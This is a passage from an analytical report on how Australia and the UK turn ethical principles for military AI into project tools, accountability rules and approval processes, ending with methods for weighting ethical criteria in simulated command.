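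Only 56 participants used the platform, and they proposed 84 hypotheses. The organisers kept those that had at least 12 contributors, at least three pieces of evidence and the agreement of more than 80% of voters. The supporting evidence also had to outweigh the opposing evidence by a set margin. After consulting people in defence, the organisers turned the remaining hypotheses into 20 topics and grouped these under five "facets".

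| Facet | Question | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Who is responsible for AI? | Education, command |
| Governance | How do people control AI? | Effectiveness, integration, transparency, human factors, scope, confidence, resilience |
| Trust | How can people trust AI? | Sovereign capability, safety, supply chain, test and evaluation, misuse and risks, authority pathway (software that leads an operator through required steps), data subjects |
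| Law | How can people use AI lawfully? | Protected symbols and surrender, de-escalation |
| Traceability | How do people record what AI does? | Explainability, accountability |

This filter favours statements on which people already agree. If the participants had split evenly over whether a machine may ever fire without permission, the hypothesis would have failed the 80% test, however good the evidence on each side. The broader topics can still cover some disputes, since "scope" includes which decisions to leave to a machine, but the list does not show where the participants disagreed.

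The organisers also drew up three tools. One is a checklist that asks a project team to describe the military setting, the decisions the AI supports, how it works with its operators, and the safeguards against misuse. The team also has to state which ethical framework it uses, employ experts and test the system.

The risk matrix has a row for each activity, with columns for the ethical issue, the risk, the planned action, the timetable, the expected outcome, the person responsible and the progress so far. In the one completed example, a team is looking for unjust bias in an algorithm, rates the risk as high and has done half the work. The expected outcome is less risk to the project, for instance because stakeholders support it more. The instructions also define risk as risk to the project's objectives, so on a literal reading, a danger to civilians would count only if it also endangered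 the project.

The third tool, the Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan, is for larger programmes whose ethical risk exceeds a threshold that the draft does not specify. In it, the contractor would explain how it intends to answer the five questions in the table, supervise its subcontractors and test the software at set stages of the design. The defence department could use the plan in its legal reviews of new weapons.

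*A method for ethical AI in Defence* presents the views of the workshop's participants, not government policy. Defence and industry had yet to comment on its draft assurance plan.

### One operator, seventeen vehicles

Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States built Allied IMPACT as a research system. In the 2018 exercise Autonomous Warrior, one operator used it to manage 17 uncrewed vehicles. Each vehicle usually needs a team of about four, so the operator was potentially doing the work of 68 people.

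The operator calls a "play" (a term from American football), such as "search an area", and the software suggests a vehicle and a route. One module checks plans against airspace rules. Another leads the operator through nine steps, based on the law of armed conflict, before a vehicle releases a weapon.

Nobody intended to deploy this version, so Gaetjens and colleagues imagined one that armed forces might use. It would estimate the operator's mental load from their voice and eye movements. When the load rose, it would show less information and take over more tasks. Machine learning might also replace the people who watch the vehicles' sensor feeds.

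Dianna Gaetjens, on secondment from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, worked on the review full-time between November 2020 and February 2021. She read documents, watched a demonstration of Allied IMPACT and interviewed six experts, including the co-authors Kate Devitt and Christopher Shanahan. One of the documents, a report on the 2018 exercise, recorded the operators' difficulties. Gaetjens then examined the imagined system under each of the 20 topics and wrote scenarios about the most serious risks. The review used an adapted version of the checklist but neither the matrix nor the assurance plan, so it tested the topics much more thoroughly than the tools.

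### Showing a busy operator less

A message that arrives during a difficult task can break an operator's concentration, so software that held messages back at busy times could improve performance. But a withheld message might turn out to be vital, and the operator might have to explain why nobody acted on it.

Some invented figures show how this problem can build up. Suppose a message has a 2% chance of changing the right decision, and that missing it would then do 100 units of harm. Hiding the message therefore does 2 units of harm on average. If an interruption does 1 unit of harm when the operator is calm and 5 when the operator is busy, the software should show the message to a calm operator and hide it from a busy one. Each decision to hide a message is sensible, but after 50 such decisions, the chance that at least one of the hidden messages mattered is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The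 filter has reduced the total harm but has also made it likely that the operator acted without knowing something important.

It is unfair to hold someone accountable for ignoring a message they never saw. Gaetjens and colleagues warn that the operator could become a "moral crumple zone", the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for a person who takes the blame for a machine they barely controlled. The 2018 system increased this risk because operators could not confirm that they had received a message, so anyone who examined the logs later would have struggled to tell whether the operator had seen it.

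The imagined system would let operators ask for more detail, but overloaded operators are the least likely to ask, so making the information available would not ensure that they see it.

Gaetjens and colleagues outline two ways to allocate accountability. Defence could share it among everyone whose decisions contributed to the outcome, including the designers. Designers would then have a reason to think about ethical risks early, but they might become crumple zones themselves. Alternatively, Defence could treat the operator as a commander who answers for the software as if it were a subordinate. This fits the military hierarchy, but the operator would need suitable training and perhaps a higher rank, because they would have replaced so many people.

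Redesign could reduce the conflict. Gaetjens and colleagues suggest that the system could show operators its rating of their mental load so that they can challenge it, and they ask whether operators should be able to switch the monitoring off. A log of what was on the screen at each moment would also help an inquiry determine whether an operator was careless or uninformed. Someone would still have to list the messages that the filter may never hold back, and that person should share the blame if the list is wrong.

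### When a less efficient algorithm may be better

Gaetjens and colleagues also ask developers to consider whether the fastest or most accurate algorithm always gives the best help. They think a less efficient one may be more appropriate if it is more consistent with "normative decision-making". They do not define this phrase, but it presumably refers to how people ought to decide.

*A method for ethical AI in Defence* gives the example of the American warship *Vincennes*, whose crew mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter in 1988 and shot it down. Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending, as an attacker might, when it was climbing. The ship's computer had recorded a civilian signal.

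A fast decision aid might have given the captain only the most likely identification. A slower one could have listed the rival explanations with the evidence for each, which is closer to how a careful person ought to decide whether to attack. The workshop's organisers suggest that the slower aid might have helped the captain notice the contrary evidence, but they concede that a captain may not have time to evaluate several explanations.

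Part of this disagreement is about facts that trials could establish. Suppose that a fast classifier is wrong in 50 cases out of 1,000, while a slower one that shows its evidence is wrong in 80. If people catch half of the errors when they can see the evidence, but only a tenth when they get a bare answer, 40 errors remain with the slower tool and 45 with the faster one. If seeing the evidence helps them catch only a third, 53 errors remain and the faster tool is better. (This leaves out cases in which people overrule a correct answer.)

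If the faster tool still led to fewer mistakes, the remaining question would be moral. A military lawyer might prefer the slower tool because a commander has to judge whether an attack is proportionate and should be able to give reasons. The families of people killed by the slower tool's additional mistakes might say they would have preferred the more accurate one. Gaetjens and colleagues raise the question for developers but do not say how many more mistakes would be acceptable.

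### A conflict told as a story

Each of the seven scenarios in the review is a short story followed by questions. One, "Different outcomes", shows what could happen when the system gives a tired operator less information.

Two operators do the same training exercise. Operator A is tired from working overtime and reacts slowly. The system rates A's mental load as high, shortens its notifications and takes over assigning vehicles. A has already given several vehicles low-priority tasks. When an urgent task comes in, one of these vehicles is the best choice, but the system is not allowed to reassign a vehicle that a human has assigned. It sends a slightly less suitable one instead, and its choices get worse as fewer vehicles remain available.

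The screen shows each assignment, but A is busy and does not ask for details. By the time A catches up, changing the assignments would disrupt missions that are under way. A lets them run, and several fail. Operator B is well rested, approves every assignment personally and completes far more missions. The questions that follow include whether A is accountable for the software's choices and whether A should suffer any consequences for being tired.

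The story shows a designer where things went wrong, which makes it more useful than general advice to balance information and accountability. The rule against reassigning vehicles presumably exists to respect human decisions. Combined with short notifications, it led the software to use worse and worse vehicles while better ones did unimportant work. A designer might let the software ask permission to take a vehicle off a low-priority task. Operators could also mark such tasks as interruptible when they assign them.

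However, the scenario's outcome was made up, so it cannot show how often such failures would happen. It cannot even show that the software's takeover caused them, because A was tired and B was not. A tired operator who kept control of every vehicle might have done even worse. An experiment could have the same operators do the exercise with and without the takeover, but testing the scenarios was outside the review's scope.

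Another scenario shows that the system can also harm its users. An operator has a condition that makes the eyes move involuntarily, and the eye tracker records this as inattention. The operator later loses a promotion to a colleague with better scores.

### Questions without priorities

Gaetjens and colleagues recommend that Defence develop an accountability framework, improve training, and set rules for collecting and using data. They also leave developers with dozens of questions. They set no minimum for performance or accountability, and they do not say how much performance Defence should give up to keep operators accountable, or who should decide. The review mainly identifies threats, while an IEEE 7000 value register would also have a place for the threshold, the control and the people who signed off.

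That is reasonable for a system nobody has built, but it means two teams could read the review carefully and build systems with opposite priorities.

The choice of interviewees also affected which problems received attention. Gaetjens and colleagues list no operators, commanders or representatives of civilians among the people they interviewed. The review did draw on operators' comments on the 2018 exercise, and operators' problems fill much of it. Civilians appear in a warning that software trained mostly on Western people and buildings might misidentify both in the Middle East. But the review does not fully analyse civilian safety, which would have required far more resources.

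Gaetjens and colleagues found the method comprehensive and effective. Devitt was the lead author of the method as well as a co-author of the review, so this is not an independent verdict. Their criticisms are more informative:

- The method has too many topics for a small team, and some will not matter for a given system. They suggest rating each topic from 1 to 3 by risk and concentrating on the 3s.
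- It does not define terms such as "ethical risk", and it uses others in unusual ways. "Accountability", for example, means keeping records of decisions, so the question of who should answer for the outcome has no clear place.
- The tools are not linked to the facets. A few questions on each topic could feed into the checklist.

These suggestions are sensible, but the first conflicts with some of the others. The proposed new topics on contestability, interfaces and possibly data would make the list longer. The rating would save time, but it would let a team give an awkward topic a 1 and ignore it, so the team should have to record its reasons.

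### Australian policy since the review

Much of the published follow-up came from people who had worked on the method. Devitt co-wrote *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security and Defence* (2021), which cites both the method and the review. Devitt and Jason Scholz, another of the method's four authors, also co-wrote the article about Athena AI.

The Australian government adopted a policy on its own use of AI in 2024, but it did not apply to defence, according to InnovationAus' *New govt AI use policy mandates accountability*. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* filled this gap in March 2026. They require AI to be lawful, to have controls in proportion to its risks, and to follow five principles, which cover accountability, bias and harm, explainability, effects on humans, and reliability and security.

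The policy does not mention the method or the review. It lists the government's 2024 policy and its 2019 ethics framework for civilian AI as the sources of its principles. It overlaps with the method on several points, but this is weak evidence that the method influenced it, because the workshop's organisers had also drawn on the 2019 framework. The policy also does not include a checklist or an assurance plan for projects to fill in, such as the British Ministry of Defence's project documents.

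It does provide part of the accountability framework that Gaetjens and colleagues wanted. Each AI system must have an Accountable Officer, an identifiable official who answers for it at its current stage, from research to retirement. This officer must document the system's risks and limitations, choose how humans will control it and make sure that users have the right training. When a system passes to another officer, the Australian Department of Defence must record the transfer. It also rules out transferring accountability to a machine.

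Commentators have mostly questioned how this will work in practice. The Strategist's *Australian Defence AI policy risks writing modern EW out of the force* supports the risk-based approach but argues that the duties of traceability and accountability are difficult to apply to electronic warfare. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, calls the policy right but notes that the military doctrine needed to apply it is still under review. Its author asks what standard a soldier must meet when AI makes a recommendation and the soldier has only seconds to approve it.

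Operator A's case raises the same difficulty. Under the policy, the Accountable Officer would answer for the system, and A for A's own contribution. The policy does not settle whether that contribution includes failing to ask for details the system left off the screen because A was overloaded.

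## How the UK Ministry of Defence turns ethical principles into project documents

The British Ministry of Defence's binding directive on AI comes with a toolkit for projects to use, unlike Australia's 2026 policy. The directive and the toolkit are both based on five ethical principles that the ministry published in 2022.

### Five principles and the people behind them

The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) sets out its ethical principles. *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive also known as Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, turns them into duties. In a values hierarchy, the principles would be at the top and most of the duties would be norms, which each project has to translate into design requirements.

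| Principle | What it means | What a project must produce |
|---|---|---|
| Human centricity | Consider the good and bad effects on everyone the system touches | A list of the groups affected and an assessment of the impact on each |
| Responsibility | Establish who answers for the system and how people control it | A statement, for each context of use, of where people are involved and who is accountable |
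| Understanding | Make sure that people understand the system well enough for their role | An analysis of how much each group needs to understand |
| Bias and harm mitigation | Look for unintended biases and harms, and reduce them | A check of the data and models for unwanted bias, and a plan for any harms that may arise |
| Reliability | Show that the system is reliable, robust and secure | Performance targets for stated operating conditions, with evidence that the system meets them |

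The first principle contains a value conflict. It requires respect for the targets of military action as well as for civilians and the ministry's own personnel, and it gives priority to human life and wellbeing "while taking account of military necessity". It doesn't specify how far military necessity may limit that priority.

The ministry developed the principles with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body that later became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (RTAU). Over 18 months, they consulted more than 100 experts and other stakeholders from defence, industry, universities, civil society, law and government, including frontline military personnel. They held interviews, roundtables and workshops, and tried out the principles on hypothetical military uses of AI. RTAU's *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022) describes some workshops in which experts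 wrote scenarios of future military AI and discussed how the government should respond. The ministry's account of the consultation does not mention the general public or people from places where British forces have fought.

A new ethics panel also advised on the principles. Its members included an engineer from the arms manufacturer BAE Systems and a co-founder of Article 36, a group that campaigns on weapons. The ministry's second permanent secretary, whom the panel advises, chaired it. The panel, including the critics the ministry had invited, had no part in making the policy on lethal autonomous weapons.

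### What a project must assess, and who approves it

JSP 936 applies to AI in everything from personnel software to autonomous vehicles, though it exempts low-risk use of ordinary office tools. A project team must assess ethical risks at the start, and again whenever a change to the project's scope or outputs alters the risk. For each affected group, the team must consider effects on physical safety, health, food, culture and other aspects of what the ministry calls human security, and any harm must have a justification that outweighs it.

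Senior leaders who oversee a system must keep evidence of their decisions about these risks. Developers must state each model's assumptions, known errors and weaknesses when they supply it. For parts of a system that carry a major risk or worse, the team should also record why it chose AI over existing technology.

The team then rates the overall risk by its likelihood and impact, and the rating determines who has to approve the project.

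| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent secretary or, exceptionally, ministers |
| Major | A body that oversees the whole of defence, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation running the project, which may delegate the decision |

Each main part of the ministry, such as the Army or the Royal Navy, also has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who must make sure its projects have suitable checks. Each one's executive board sends the second permanent secretary a yearly statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence. When a system moves from development to operational use, the senior officer on the receiving side must understand and accept its risks. If a system is causing severe harm or poses a catastrophic risk, the ministry must safely stop its development or use until the risk is under control.

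The Ministry of Defence bases approval on the "residual" risk, which is the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. Suppose a team is building a tool that ranks surveillance images so that analysts look first at those most likely to show hostile vehicles. In a year, the tool would label 100 civilian vehicles as hostile, but an analyst checks each one before anyone acts. If analysts catch 95 of these mistakes, five remain, and the team might rate the risk as moderate and get approval from its own organisation. If overworked analysts catch only half, 50 remain, and the same tool might need a minister's approval. The rating therefore assumes that the analysts' checks work, which a minister might want to question.

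This rule makes sense because nearly every weapon carries a severe risk before anyone adds safeguards, and if all of them went to ministers, approval could become a formality. But a team should have to show that analysts catch 95 out of 100 mistakes before it counts their checks as a safeguard. The directive gives special attention to AI in "kinetic effects" (the use of physical force) and to novel or contentious uses. It doesn't make clear whether these cases always go to the ministry's AI policy unit or only when their rating is high.

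According to the directive, teams "will almost always" have to balance the principles against each other, and may have to accept some ethical risk to meet military requirements. In that case, the senior officer must make sure that someone identifies and manages the risks of the trade-off. Apart from the law, the directive sets no general limit on how far a team may compromise a principle.

The nearest thing to such a limit is an optional test called "globally at least equivalent", under which AI should perform at least as well as whatever it replaces. If "globally" means "overall", a system could pass while moving harm from one group to another. For example, analysts working alone might miss eight hostile vehicles and wrongly flag five civilian ones, while analysts with the ranking tool miss four and wrongly flag seven. The tool would cut total errors from 13 to 11, reducing the risk to the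 troops those vehicles threaten but increasing the risk to civilians. A fairer test would set a separate limit for each kind of error, as minimum thresholds do.

### Six kinds of stakeholder in one surveillance tool

The second part of *JSP 936*, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not public. Outsiders know about it mainly from an online set of discussion cards, *UK MOD AI Ethics Principles*, which King's College London and the consultancy Compass Ethics produced with the ministry's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). One card, *Who or what should be considered stakeholders for AI-enabled systems?*, explains the toolkit's six kinds of stakeholder. The table applies them to the image-ranking tool, with illustrative wishes in the last column.

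| Kind of stakeholder | Who they are here | What they might want |
|---|---|---|
| Creators, who build, own, buy or maintain the system | Data scientists, the supplier, procurement managers | Clear requirements and protection of trade secrets |
| Operators, who give it inputs and receive its outputs | Image analysts | Few false alarms, and a reason for each high ranking |
| Executors, who make decisions informed by it | The commander who sends a patrol or orders an attack | No missed threats, and a realistic measure of uncertainty |
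| Decision subjects, whom those decisions affect | Enemy fighters, local civilians, British troops | Early warning for the troops, and no mistaken attacks on civilians |
| Data subjects, whose data trained it | People in the training images, including photos from social media | Privacy and lawful use of their pictures |
| Examiners, who test, audit or investigate it | Testers, lawyers, policy advisers | Complete records and access to test results |

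One person can belong to several of these groups. An analyst who decides which images to pass on is both an operator and an executor, and creators often help to test their own system. The scheme is more precise than dividing stakeholders into direct and indirect, because it separates the person who reads the screen from the one who gives the order. It also includes people in old photographs, whom designers could easily forget. However, "decision subjects" combines British troops, enemy fighters and civilians, whose interests are often opposed, so a team would have to divide this group further before weighing those interests.

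Going through the groups can reveal a problem with the design. The tool puts images that probably show hostile vehicles at the top of the list. If one of them shows a vehicle on a street, a picture of that street an hour earlier, with children playing and no vehicle, would go to the bottom, where no analyst has time to look. Yet the commander needs that picture to judge whether an attack would cause excessive civilian harm. The team could require the tool to retrieve every recent image of a site, regardless of rank, whenever an analyst proposes the site as a target. Testers could check this with sites for which they already know all the images.

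Finding out what these groups want is harder than identifying them. According to the card, a team can easily consult the decision subjects of a personnel system, because they work for the ministry, but it may be impossible to consult enemy forces who are the decision subjects of a surveillance system. JSP 936 requires teams to identify affected people and assess the impact on them, but teams can do both without consulting anyone.

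It also requires them to involve "users" in development and testing, which a footnote defines to include people "affected by the system". The footnote would give a team good grounds for inviting aid workers, or refugees who have lived under military drones, to speak for the villagers under the camera. Read literally, it would require the villagers themselves to help test the system, though presumably nobody in the ministry reads it that way.

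### What the cards advise when principles compete

The cards are for developers, many of whom have never formally studied ethics. The makers interviewed hundreds of people and arranged the cards as a tree. The trunk introduces the principles, the roots cover ethical theory, the leaves deal with practice and the fruit are case studies. The case studies on human centricity, listed in *Human Centricity*, concern humanitarian aid, recruitment, the monitoring of military divers, and teams of people and machines, and none of their titles mentions weapons.

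A card on ethical risk, *The UK's AI Principles*, reproduces the five questions with which the unpublished toolkit begins:

1. What are you trying to achieve?
2. Why are you using AI?
3. Who might be affected, and how?
4. Where will people use the system?
5. How might it fail, and with what consequences?

Teams record their answers in an evidence log and add to it as they learn more. They also consider the harm that might follow from not using the system. They can consult a non-public library of earlier projects to see which concerns other teams faced and how they dealt with them. The card recommends this library to teams in a hurry and warns that making a bad decision faster than an opponent gives no strategic advantage.

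Another card, *How do we balance or choose between competing Principles?*, gives advice on conflicts, starting with the limits of rules. The First Additional Protocol requires attackers to warn civilians before an attack that may affect them, unless circumstances do not permit it. An attacker could give the warning and still find the area full of people who are too old or ill to leave, or who suspect a trap. Giving the warning doesn't release the attacker from the duty to protect them.

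Sometimes the circumstances remove the conflict, as when a target is at sea and there are no civilian vessels within five miles. A third consideration may also decide the matter, as when a medic who cannot choose between two equally wounded patients treats the one who starts to bleed internally. If neither happens, the card relies on "professional discretion", the everyday moral judgement of competent professionals. According to the card, experienced military operators can usually find solutions that peers, chiefs, lawyers and "even the enemy" would accept, but it does not include civilians in that list.

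This is sensible advice for a commander, who judges one attack with the facts of that day available. But a developer has to choose a ranking rule months earlier for thousands of images, and may lack the military experience on which professional discretion depends. The card acknowledges part of this problem when it warns that nobody can simply program reasonableness. It concludes that an AI system must present information in a way that lets people exercise judgement. That is a reason for the image-ranking tool to show the analyst how uncertain each ranking is, but it does not help the team decide how many false alarms to accept.

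Another card, *How do we balance military effectiveness with broader impacts on humans*, rules out military necessity as a justification for anything the law of armed conflict forbids, but leaves the balance within the law as a matter of judgement.

### Harm workshops with a supplier

In an account the government published in September 2024, the software company Kainos described how project teams discussed the principles while working on AI experiments for Dstl and the Defence AI Centre. Kainos was the supplier and wrote the account partly to show that its work was useful.

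Each workshop brought data scientists, engineers, user researchers, testers and managers together with subject experts from the ministry. A data ethicist guided them through the five principles, and they wrote down the planned system's possible benefits and harms, along with measures to reduce the harms. They also discussed unintended uses and misuse. Because they covered all five principles in one session, they could notice where two principles conflicted. The team then added some of the measures to the project plan and repeated the exercise at later stages.

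According to Kainos, the workshops influenced test plans, checks for bias in the data, and decisions about where a person should be involved in the process. They also led teams to write "model cards" (short descriptions of how a model works and where it fails) and explanations for people without AI expertise. These are changes to real projects, and most of the cases so far offer no evidence of any. But Kainos names no system and gives no example of a harm, a trade-off or a rejected measure. Readers therefore can't tell whether any workshop led a team to accept a slower, more expensive or less capable system for the sake of a principle.

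Everyone Kainos mentions was building the system or worked for the ministry. In the toolkit's terms, creators took part, and probably some operators, but Kainos mentions no decision subjects from outside the ministry. The only limitation Kainos acknowledges is that teams have to repeat the work whenever someone finds a new use for the system.

### What the senior officers reported

The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 27 September 2024* (2024) described the senior officers as "in the foothills of this journey together". A year later, the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarised the officers' first statements and described the ministry's implementation of responsible AI as "at a formative stage".

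Seventeen organisations had appointed a senior officer, and more than half had introduced guidance or training on AI ethics. Some had built the requirements of JSP 936 into their existing checks, while a minority said they did not yet use AI. In every statement, the main difficulty was a shortage of suitably qualified people. The work of turning general policy into instructions for particular uses was unfinished. Suppliers varied in ability, contract terms were inconsistent, and some organisations did not know enough about AI to be demanding customers.

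The report discusses skills candidly but offers little evidence about ethics. It concludes from organisations' own statements that they manage ethical risks in "appropriate" ways. It does not give the number of projects at each risk level or the number that went to ministers, and it describes no trade-offs. It also limits the senior officers to a "strategic and facilitative" role and leaves most risks to local managers. In Australia, by contrast, each AI system has its own Accountable Officer.

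The Ministry of Defence's *Minutes of 11th EAP meeting* (2025), from its ethics panel, record a suggestion that the ministry publish case studies showing how it has applied its ethical principles, since each case raises different trade-offs. The studies could also show who, besides senior officers, makes the decisions.

Since then, the pressure to move quickly has grown. In June 2026, the Defence Secretary and other leaders sent staff a letter, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (Ministry of Defence, 2026), about adopting AI faster than Britain's adversaries. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) says the ministry still needs to be equipped to be an "intelligent customer", the same weakness the senior officers had reported.

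Critics outside the ministry want stronger safeguards. Cole and Wilkinson (2026) called for them in October in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*. Writing for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence the same month, Overton (2026) argued in *Britain's military AI revolution* that secrecy, dependence on private contractors and weak safeguards raise doubts about human control.

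In November, *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) reported, based on a freedom of information request, that the ministry keeps no central record of where staff use AI in policy documents and leaves individuals to verify what the AI produces. JSP 936 requires a label on documents made with AI but exempts low-risk use of office tools. It does not require a central count, so the lack of one does not prove a breach. Without one, however, it would be hard to find out how often staff forget the label.

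### Five choices inside the guidance

Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2024), in *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence*, argue that whoever writes guidance on applying ethical principles is already answering some of the moral questions, even though the task looks technical. They reviewed research on AI governance and found five places where this happens. They wrote before the British directive, JSP 936, was public and examined American and Australian guidance instead, so the last column of the table applies their argument to a document they did not examine.

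| Choice | What is at stake | What JSP 936 does |
|---|---|---|
| Model of the system's lifecycle | With too few stages, teams overlook risks, and with too many, the guidance becomes unwieldy | Lets projects choose their own model, but requires assessment at the outset and after major changes |
| Scope of stakeholder involvement | Wide participation is more democratic but slower, and harder to combine with secrecy | Requires teams to identify everyone affected and to involve "users" |
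| Goal of accountability | Checks beforehand help to enforce the principles, while reports afterwards help to justify decisions and build public trust | Relies mainly on approval beforehand, with yearly internal statements |
| Auditing | Insiders know more about the system, while outsiders are more independent, and numbers miss part of the context | Recommends independent ethics assurance for large or risky projects |
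| Transparency | Openness builds trust but may reveal military secrets | Asks for as much openness as security allows |

An audit can settle a value question through the pass mark it sets. Suppose the image-ranking tool must rank at least 90% of images with hostile vehicles high enough for an analyst to see them. Testers use 1,000 such images, 900 from open country and 100 from towns. The tool ranks 873 of the first group and 60 of the second high enough, or 93% overall. It passes, although it ranks 40% of the town images too low, and errors in towns may endanger the most civilians. It would have failed if the auditors had required 90% in each setting. By choosing one overall figure, they decided that good results in open country can make up for poor ones in towns.

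An auditor could not tell, even from separate figures, whether analysts had begun to treat every low-ranked image as harmless. The auditor would have to watch them work and talk to them. Blanchard and colleagues therefore advise against relying too heavily on numbers. They also want third parties to audit suppliers, and would treat a supplier's refusal as a warning sign.

Transparency involves a similar choice, because a ministry cannot publish everything about a weapon. Rows of asterisks replace some passages in the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2023). The unpublished toolkit is a more serious obstacle, because the public cannot check how teams are supposed to decide whether a risk is moderate or major. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that an organisation that has to withhold information should publish its criteria for doing so. The ministry could say, for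 example, that it conceals the range of a sensor but never the kinds of people who took part in an assessment. This would help only if the criteria were that specific, since a criterion such as "national security" could cover almost anything.

They also recommend dividing the lifecycle into a moderate number of stages, choosing the goal of accountability before the tools, and asking practical questions about participation, such as when stakeholders take part and whether they share the blame if things go wrong. They think none of this will work unless the organisation treats ethics as a normal part of the job.

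One objection is that a ministry can combine some of these options if it is willing to pay. It can assess a system both before and after use, and have both insiders and outsiders audit it. Blanchard and colleagues accept this, so the trade-off in these cases is mostly between ethics and money or time. Participation and secrecy are harder to reconcile, because spending more does not get civilian participants the security clearance they would need.

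A more serious objection is that Blanchard and colleagues leave the five choices to the defence organisation, in consultation with stakeholders, and tell it to follow the spirit of its principles. They argue that principles cannot settle conflicts on their own, and it is unclear why the spirit of those principles would do better. The organisation would also choose which stakeholders to consult, even on the question of how much to consult them. The three also have ties to the ministry, since Dstl funded their work and Taddeo was a member of the ministry's ethics panel, though they still criticised military guidance. According to the Oxford Internet Institute, Dstl then paid for a further project by Taddeo and others, which ran until February 2026 and studied the friction between military necessity and ethical principles.

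The ministry could partly answer this objection by recording who made each of the five choices, what the alternatives were and who disagreed, much as an IEEE 7000 value register does for a ranking of values. It could publish some of that record even if the systems are secret.

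## Calculating weights for ethical criteria in simulated command

The British directive on AI leaves people to balance competing principles one project at a time. A military simulation can contain far more ethical choices than people could discuss this way. A person who spent one minute on each of 10,000 choices would need almost a week without sleep.

In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (July 2025), Taylan Akay, Harrison Tolley and Hussein Abbass of the University of New South Wales propose that software calculate the weight of each ethical criterion while the simulation runs. It would base the weights mainly on the simulation's own results.

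### What the commander still decides

Before the simulation, people design the measures for judging options. For harm to non-combatants, Akay and colleagues suggest separate measures of physical, functional, economic, psychological and social harm. During the simulation, software generates situations, scores the options in each and combines the scores. After the simulation, it presents a few options to the commander, who chooses one. The commander also judges the options against any principle that nobody could quantify.

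This keeps a person at the start and end of the process, but the weights determine which plans the commander sees. If the software tests 1,000 plans and presents the best five, it has discarded 995 using weights that no person chose. Akay and colleagues add that an autonomous weapon could use the same method to decide whether to fire at a target, in which case no commander would make the final choice.

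The proposal also makes the very large assumption that good measures of the ethical criteria already exist. Akay and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the measures to future work. They concede that proportionality is hard to measure because it involves comparing estimated casualties with military effects that are difficult to quantify. Weights cannot correct a bad measure, so if the measure of civilian harm counted only people killed in the attack itself, a plan that destroyed a town's water supply could get a perfect score on that criterion regardless of its weight.

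The ASIMOV programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, aims to create benchmarks for how well autonomous systems handle ethically difficult military situations, according to ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025). *REBAR* (2026) describes a benchmark that tested an autonomous agent in 215 simulated configurations with 12 levels of ethical difficulty. The agent scored poorly on avoiding targets near civilian bystanders, even in the easier configurations, and the paper concludes that nobody should deploy it where bystanders are likely.

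### Weighted sums and stated weights

Multi-criteria decision analysis is a family of methods for comparing options on several criteria. The simplest is the weighted sum, in which the analyst multiplies an option's score on each criterion by that criterion's weight and adds up the results. The total for option *i* is Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*s*ᵢⱼ, where *s*ᵢⱼ is its score on criterion *j* and *w*ⱼ is the weight of that criterion. The weights normally add up to 1.

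Suppose a unit has three plans for reaching an outpost. The figures are invented, and the scores on each criterion run from 0 for the worst plan to 1 for the best.

| Plan | Civilians at risk | Delay in hours | Score for risk | Score for delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If stakeholders give risk a weight of 0.8 and delay a weight of 0.2, plan A scores highest at 0.8, followed by B at 0.53 and C at 0.2.

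These weights imply an exchange rate between civilians at risk and hours of delay. The weight of 0.8 is spread over a difference of two civilians, so each civilian counts for 0.4. The weight of 0.2 is spread over a difference of 11 hours, so each hour counts for about 0.018. Sparing one civilian from risk is therefore worth 22 hours of delay. If plan C had put 14 civilians at risk instead of 4, the same weights would have made sparing one civilian worth less than four hours of delay. Stakeholders who state their weights before they know the range of the options can't know what exchange rate they are accepting.

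The British government's guidance *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* tells analysts to use "swing weights" instead of deriving weights from importance alone. Participants judge how much the difference between the best and worst options on each criterion matters. Safety is important in a family car, for example, but it should get little weight if all the cars under consideration are about equally safe. People do not seem to make this adjustment unprompted. In the two experiments reported in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, the weights people gave when they rated importance directly did not change with the range of outcomes.

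Decision-makers can also wait until they see the options and then choose without stating any weights. Akay and colleagues consider this infeasible when there are many criteria, partly because one option then rarely beats another on all of them, so few can be ruled out. If two options have random, independent scores on two criteria, one beats the other on both half the time. With ten criteria, one beats the other on all ten in only one case out of 512.

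### Weights from the spread of the data

Entropy weighting needs no stakeholders, because it calculates the weights from the options themselves. It gives more weight to a criterion on which the options vary more, and it is often cited as the most popular weighting technique, according to *Sensitivity Assessment of Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Methods in Chemical Engineering Optimization Applications* (2024). The standard calculation, which *A Strong Sustainability Paradigm Based Analytical Hierarchy Process (SSP-AHP) Method* (2023) applies to healthcare systems, has three steps:

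*p*ᵢⱼ = *x*ᵢⱼ / Σᵢ *x*ᵢⱼ

*h*ⱼ = −(1 / ln *m*) Σᵢ *p*ᵢⱼ ln *p*ᵢⱼ

*w*ⱼ = (1 − *h*ⱼ) / Σₖ (1 − *h*ₖ)

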